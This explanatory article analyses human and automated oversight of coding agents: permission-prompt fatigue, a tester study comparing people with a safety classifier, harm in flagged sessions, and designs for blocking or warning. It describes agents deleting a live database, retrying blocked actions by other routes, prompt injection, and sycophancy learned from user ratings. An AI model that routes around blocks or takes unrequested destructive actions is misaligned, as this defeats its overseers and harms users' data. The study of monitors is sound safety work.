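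Plans also give users more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, a user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, and she rejects the plan if she objects to any step. She will then reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of such plans. Real plans are less simple, but users could reject many more plans than commands while reading both with the same care. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one.

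Users' settings are more direct evidence that many have stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which gives it almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment where mistakes were harmless, but permission prompts were not protecting the rest.

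### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands. The counts Anthropic published give this breakdown:

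| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% even early in a session. Showing people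 fewer prompts might therefore help less than the decline suggests, unless the prompts also make the danger easier to recognise.

The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer looking after a customer database has more reason to read carefully. But people who know they are taking part in an evaluation may take more care than usual. With more than 1,000 testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points, but that margin doesn't measure how well the figure applies to developers at work.

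Anthropic also did not report the share of safe commands that the testers and auto mode rejected in this study. A fair comparison needs those figures, because a reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. The danger in these commands was clear, whereas in the test by Ji and colleagues, forbidden targets closely resembled permitted ones, and auto mode let most of the unauthorised actions through.

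Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, paid for the study and published it in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The gap of 75 percentage points is wide enough that routine prompts probably let many dangerous commands through, but someone without a stake in the product should repeat the study with developers working on their own code. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

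### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

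Users chose their own mode, so this was not an experiment. A developer might keep manual approval on for work on live systems, as Anthropic recommends, and use auto mode for safer projects. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally protective.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63. If the safety systems flagged those 63 along with 937 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

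The rating method could also favour auto mode. Auto mode's classifier mostly fails by treating a loose remark as permission. If the model that rated the sessions made the same mistake, it would record the resulting harm as something the user had asked for. To find out which mode is safer, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one or the other and have people who don't know which mode was used review a random sample of all their sessions.

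### Whether agents push people out of oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that clicking through warnings out of fatigue is part of a longer decline in people's ability to oversee agents. Overseeing an agent takes attention, skill at the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. As the agent takes over more of the work, users practise the task less and follow the agent less closely, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983.

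The three researchers add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. A tired user tends to approve whatever is easy to skim, so training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review harder. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a reason to take this seriously, since OpenAI thought training on users' ratings had contributed to the sycophancy. But nobody has shown the whole loop in agents, and some of the evidence for declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

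Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that people should be able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

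The rise in interruptions shows that experienced users are still paying some attention, but not that they stop harmful actions. Users who have turned off prompts can't reject them, so they will raise some of their objections by interrupting instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the data don't count them separately.

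Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will not simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People can judge search results at leisure, but someone overseeing an agent has to follow its plan while the agent carries it out. Anthropic found that half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks at the screen once every few minutes will miss many of them.

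Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to check whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's tester study did this with permission prompts. A similar test could help settle the dispute by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the sessions of experienced users who have turned prompts off, to see whether they interrupt in time. The researchers warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance.

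They also suggest that users record their own view before reading the agent's recommendation, review related changes as a batch, take breaks, and regularly do the task without AI. People may dislike some of these measures, since early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not follow from its capability.

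### Log, warn, ask, block or stop

A designer can also choose a response that demands less of the user's attention:

| Response | What happens to the action | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | It runs | Time spent reading the log later | The damage is already done |
| Warn the user | It runs while she reads | A moment's attention | She may be away or too slow |
| Ask the user | It waits for her answer | A decision and a delay | She may approve it by habit |
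| Block it and let the agent retry | It does not run | One more attempt | The agent may find another harmful route |
| Stop the session | It does not run | The rest of the work | Frequent false alarms make the agent useless |

A response prevents more harm than it costs if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the share of flags that are correct, *H* is the harm the response prevents when the flag is correct, and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. If 17% of flags are correct, the harm has to be about five times the cost of a false alarm. If 2% are correct, it has to be about 48 times. Asking before an agent deletes customer records easily passes this test, but asking before it changes a comment in a file does not. The calculation also assumes that the response works, so for warnings and questions *H* has to shrink in proportion to how often users ignore them.

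#### Blocking and retrying

Auto mode blocks an action it flags and lets the agent try something safer. Anthropic says this makes false positives tolerable, because the agent usually finds another way and the user loses little time. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask because a program started the agent, auto mode ends the session instead.

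False alarms alone would rarely trigger this rule if they were independent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that three particular acceptable calls would all be blocked is about one in 16 million, and it would take around 5,000 acceptable calls to collect twenty false blocks. When the rule does apply, the agent has probably kept pursuing something it shouldn't, or the classifier has repeatedly misclassified a legitimate task. Involving the user makes sense in either case, although she then faces the same manual prompts that the testers handled badly. Users might pay more attention to a prompt that appears rarely and follows a series of blocks, but the tester study did not examine this.

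Retrying also gives an agent more chances to get a harmful action through. Suppose it tries three ways to reach the same unwanted result, and auto mode has an independent 17% chance of missing each. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure could be quite different, because auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block and its errors on similar commands are probably related. But designers should measure misses over a series of attempts as well as for each call.

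#### Warnings the agent receives

A warning can go to the agent instead of the user. When auto mode detects what look like planted instructions in a file or web page, it adds a warning to the text the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of whether the warning helped.

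#### When damage takes seconds

A warning prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the damage is done

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a database in nine seconds. If a monitor had flagged the command after one second, a user at her desk might have needed three seconds to notice the warning, four to understand it and two to stop the agent. She would have acted after ten seconds, one second too late. If she had been away from her desk, she would have seen even an accurate warning only after the database was gone.

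Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reached a related conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that stepping in is meaningful only if users have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small departure becomes a serious failure. For a fast deletion, the software has to give users time to act, either by holding the command until they answer or by keeping a copy they can restore.

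Holding every command for approval would bring back the stream of prompts that people accept without reading, but holding only irreversible ones might be manageable. Anthropic used a language model to classify a sample of almost a million tool calls that customers' software made through its API. The model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, which would mean about one prompt in a session of 110 calls. However, it relied on the context of individual calls, which may not show what a command will affect, so it could have mistaken the Replit deletion for a reversible one.

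The agent may make better use of the user's attention by asking about its plan, since people already object to plans often. If the plan includes "delete these four branches from the shared server", she can object before the agent deletes any of them, without having to work out what a line of code will do. The monitor still has to check the commands that follow, because the agent may depart from the plan she approved.
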